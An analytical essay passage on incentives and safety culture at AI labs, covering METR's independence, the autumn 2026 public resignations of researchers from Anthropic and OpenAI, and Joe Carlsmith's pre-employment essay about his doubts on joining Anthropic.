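Incentives explain much of what followed. METR earns nothing when a lab releases a model, so it has no reason to play down a model's dangers to help sell it. Anthropic adopted METR's idea of a safety framework, then gave up its most demanding promise when competition made it hard to keep. METR never faced that choice, so it would be unfair to credit it with a stronger culture for never having broken such a promise. Caution can still hurt METR, because it depends on labs for access to their models and data, and a lab that dislikes a report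 can share less next time. METR still criticised Anthropic's risk report in November 2026. Donors worried about AI may also reward alarming results more than reassuring ones.

Both incentives and habits matter. People choose their incentives when they choose an employer, so a researcher who gives up valuable shares to work for a non-profit probably already differed from colleagues. Former lab staff also bring skills that outsiders lack, such as knowing which internal records would reveal a problem. Still, these organisations come closest to keeping the founders' background the same while changing what the founders stand to gain, and the change in behaviour was large.

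### The resignations of autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, resigned from Anthropic on September 8 after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* quotes him as writing, "Neither company is acting responsibly." According to PBS, he said both cared more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety. He complained that the safety work at both labs could not stand up to the pressure around it, not that it was fake.

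If Coxon is right, the two labs had become alike on the most important point, whatever their founders disagreed about in 2020. That suggests convergence, but it would also fit a belief shared by the founders of Anthropic and OpenAI that careful people have to be at the frontier.

Fortune (2026) reports that two current Anthropic employees publicly confirmed some of what Coxon said. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science and wrote that "Jacob is correct here" about how seriously people at Anthropic take the possibility of AI killing on an enormous scale. That a senior researcher can publicly agree with a man who has just resigned in protest shows that Anthropic has kept some room for employees to voice concerns. But it also means that staff discuss the danger routinely and the work continues regardless. In Schein's terms, fear of catastrophe is an espoused belief among Anthropic's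 staff, and the deeper assumption may be that they have to build the technology anyway.

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned a few weeks later and explained why in The Atlantic. As Constantin summarises the essay, Robinson wrote that OpenAI had thrived by trial and error, an approach that no longer suited such capable systems. He described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices, but thought the company was rushing from launch to launch without taking enough care. He wanted labs to plan slowly, as nuclear power plants do, and to have enough layers of backup that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models did not become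 more capable than it could safely manage.

Robinson wrote, "AI companies don't know how – but other people do." If Robinson is right, a founder can't bring this kind of safety practice from any AI lab, because none has it. Uber's self-driving unit was in a similar position after its fatal crash, and hired someone from aviation.

Shaya Zarkesh, a former Anthropic researcher, argued in a letter to his old colleagues that Anthropic can hardly set an example for rival labs after turning them against it, according to EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs*. He thought Amodei had been dismissive of an important safety disclosure by OpenAI. After leaving, he talked to other people in the industry and became convinced that his earlier view of Sam Altman was "far too cynical". Zarkesh also praised Anthropic for attracting altruistic people and for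 its research and policy work. The article includes no reply from Anthropic.

Zarkesh's change of mind hints that the founders may have passed on the distrust of OpenAI's leaders that they felt when they left. Six years later, he reconsidered his own distrust of Altman only after leaving Anthropic. Altman has critics outside Anthropic too, so Zarkesh might have picked up the attitude elsewhere. But a company loses little by distrusting a rival, so it makes sense that this norm would spread to new staff more easily than a willingness to give up sales.

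### Who speaks and who stays quiet

Few staff leave, and the few leavers who resign in public are unusual, so Coxon, Robinson and Zarkesh can't tell us what a typical employee thinks. Fortune notes that most earlier public criticism from departing researchers was aimed at OpenAI. This is weaker evidence in Anthropic's favour than it looks, because on Zeki's figures for 2025, OpenAI lost about 3.9 times as many researchers and engineers as Anthropic for the same number of hires (22 divided by 5.7). Even if leavers from both labs were equally likely to complain, we would expect to hear more complaints about OpenAI.

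What a critic gains or gives up by speaking also matters. Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, as he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and said he was leaving the industry. He had no new employer to please, and his decision probably cost him a lot of money. Leike's criticism of OpenAI helped the company he joined two weeks later, so a listener in 2024 had more reason to check it, though the missing computing power supports him.

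Those who stay have shares as well, and they owe their employer confidentiality. One of the fullest accounts of these pressures comes from Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to help design the character of Anthropic's models. Before starting, he published a long essay about his doubts. He put the chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's future in double digits, and wrote that neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence. He joined because he thought the world was probably better with Anthropic than without it, and because he expected to do useful work there. He also felt better about its attitude to safety than about some of its competitors'.

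Carlsmith expected the job to put pressure on his judgement. He agreed with Anthropic that he would need its approval only for writing about his work there, and planned his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see the shares lose value. He worried that Anthropic was absorbing too much of the field's safety talent, which could lead to groupthink and make people reluctant to criticise the company. He also wished he were more confident that it would drop out of the race if that became the right thing to do. He showed the essay to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it, though he was speaking only for himself.

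The essay is also useful evidence because it records what one careful person believed before Anthropic could influence him, including that he was more worried about misaligned AI than the typical person at Anthropic. If he plays down that risk in a few years, readers can compare the two positions and ask what changed his mind. Hardly anyone who went from OpenAI to Anthropic left such a record, so it is usually impossible to tell whether they brought their views with them or acquired them there.
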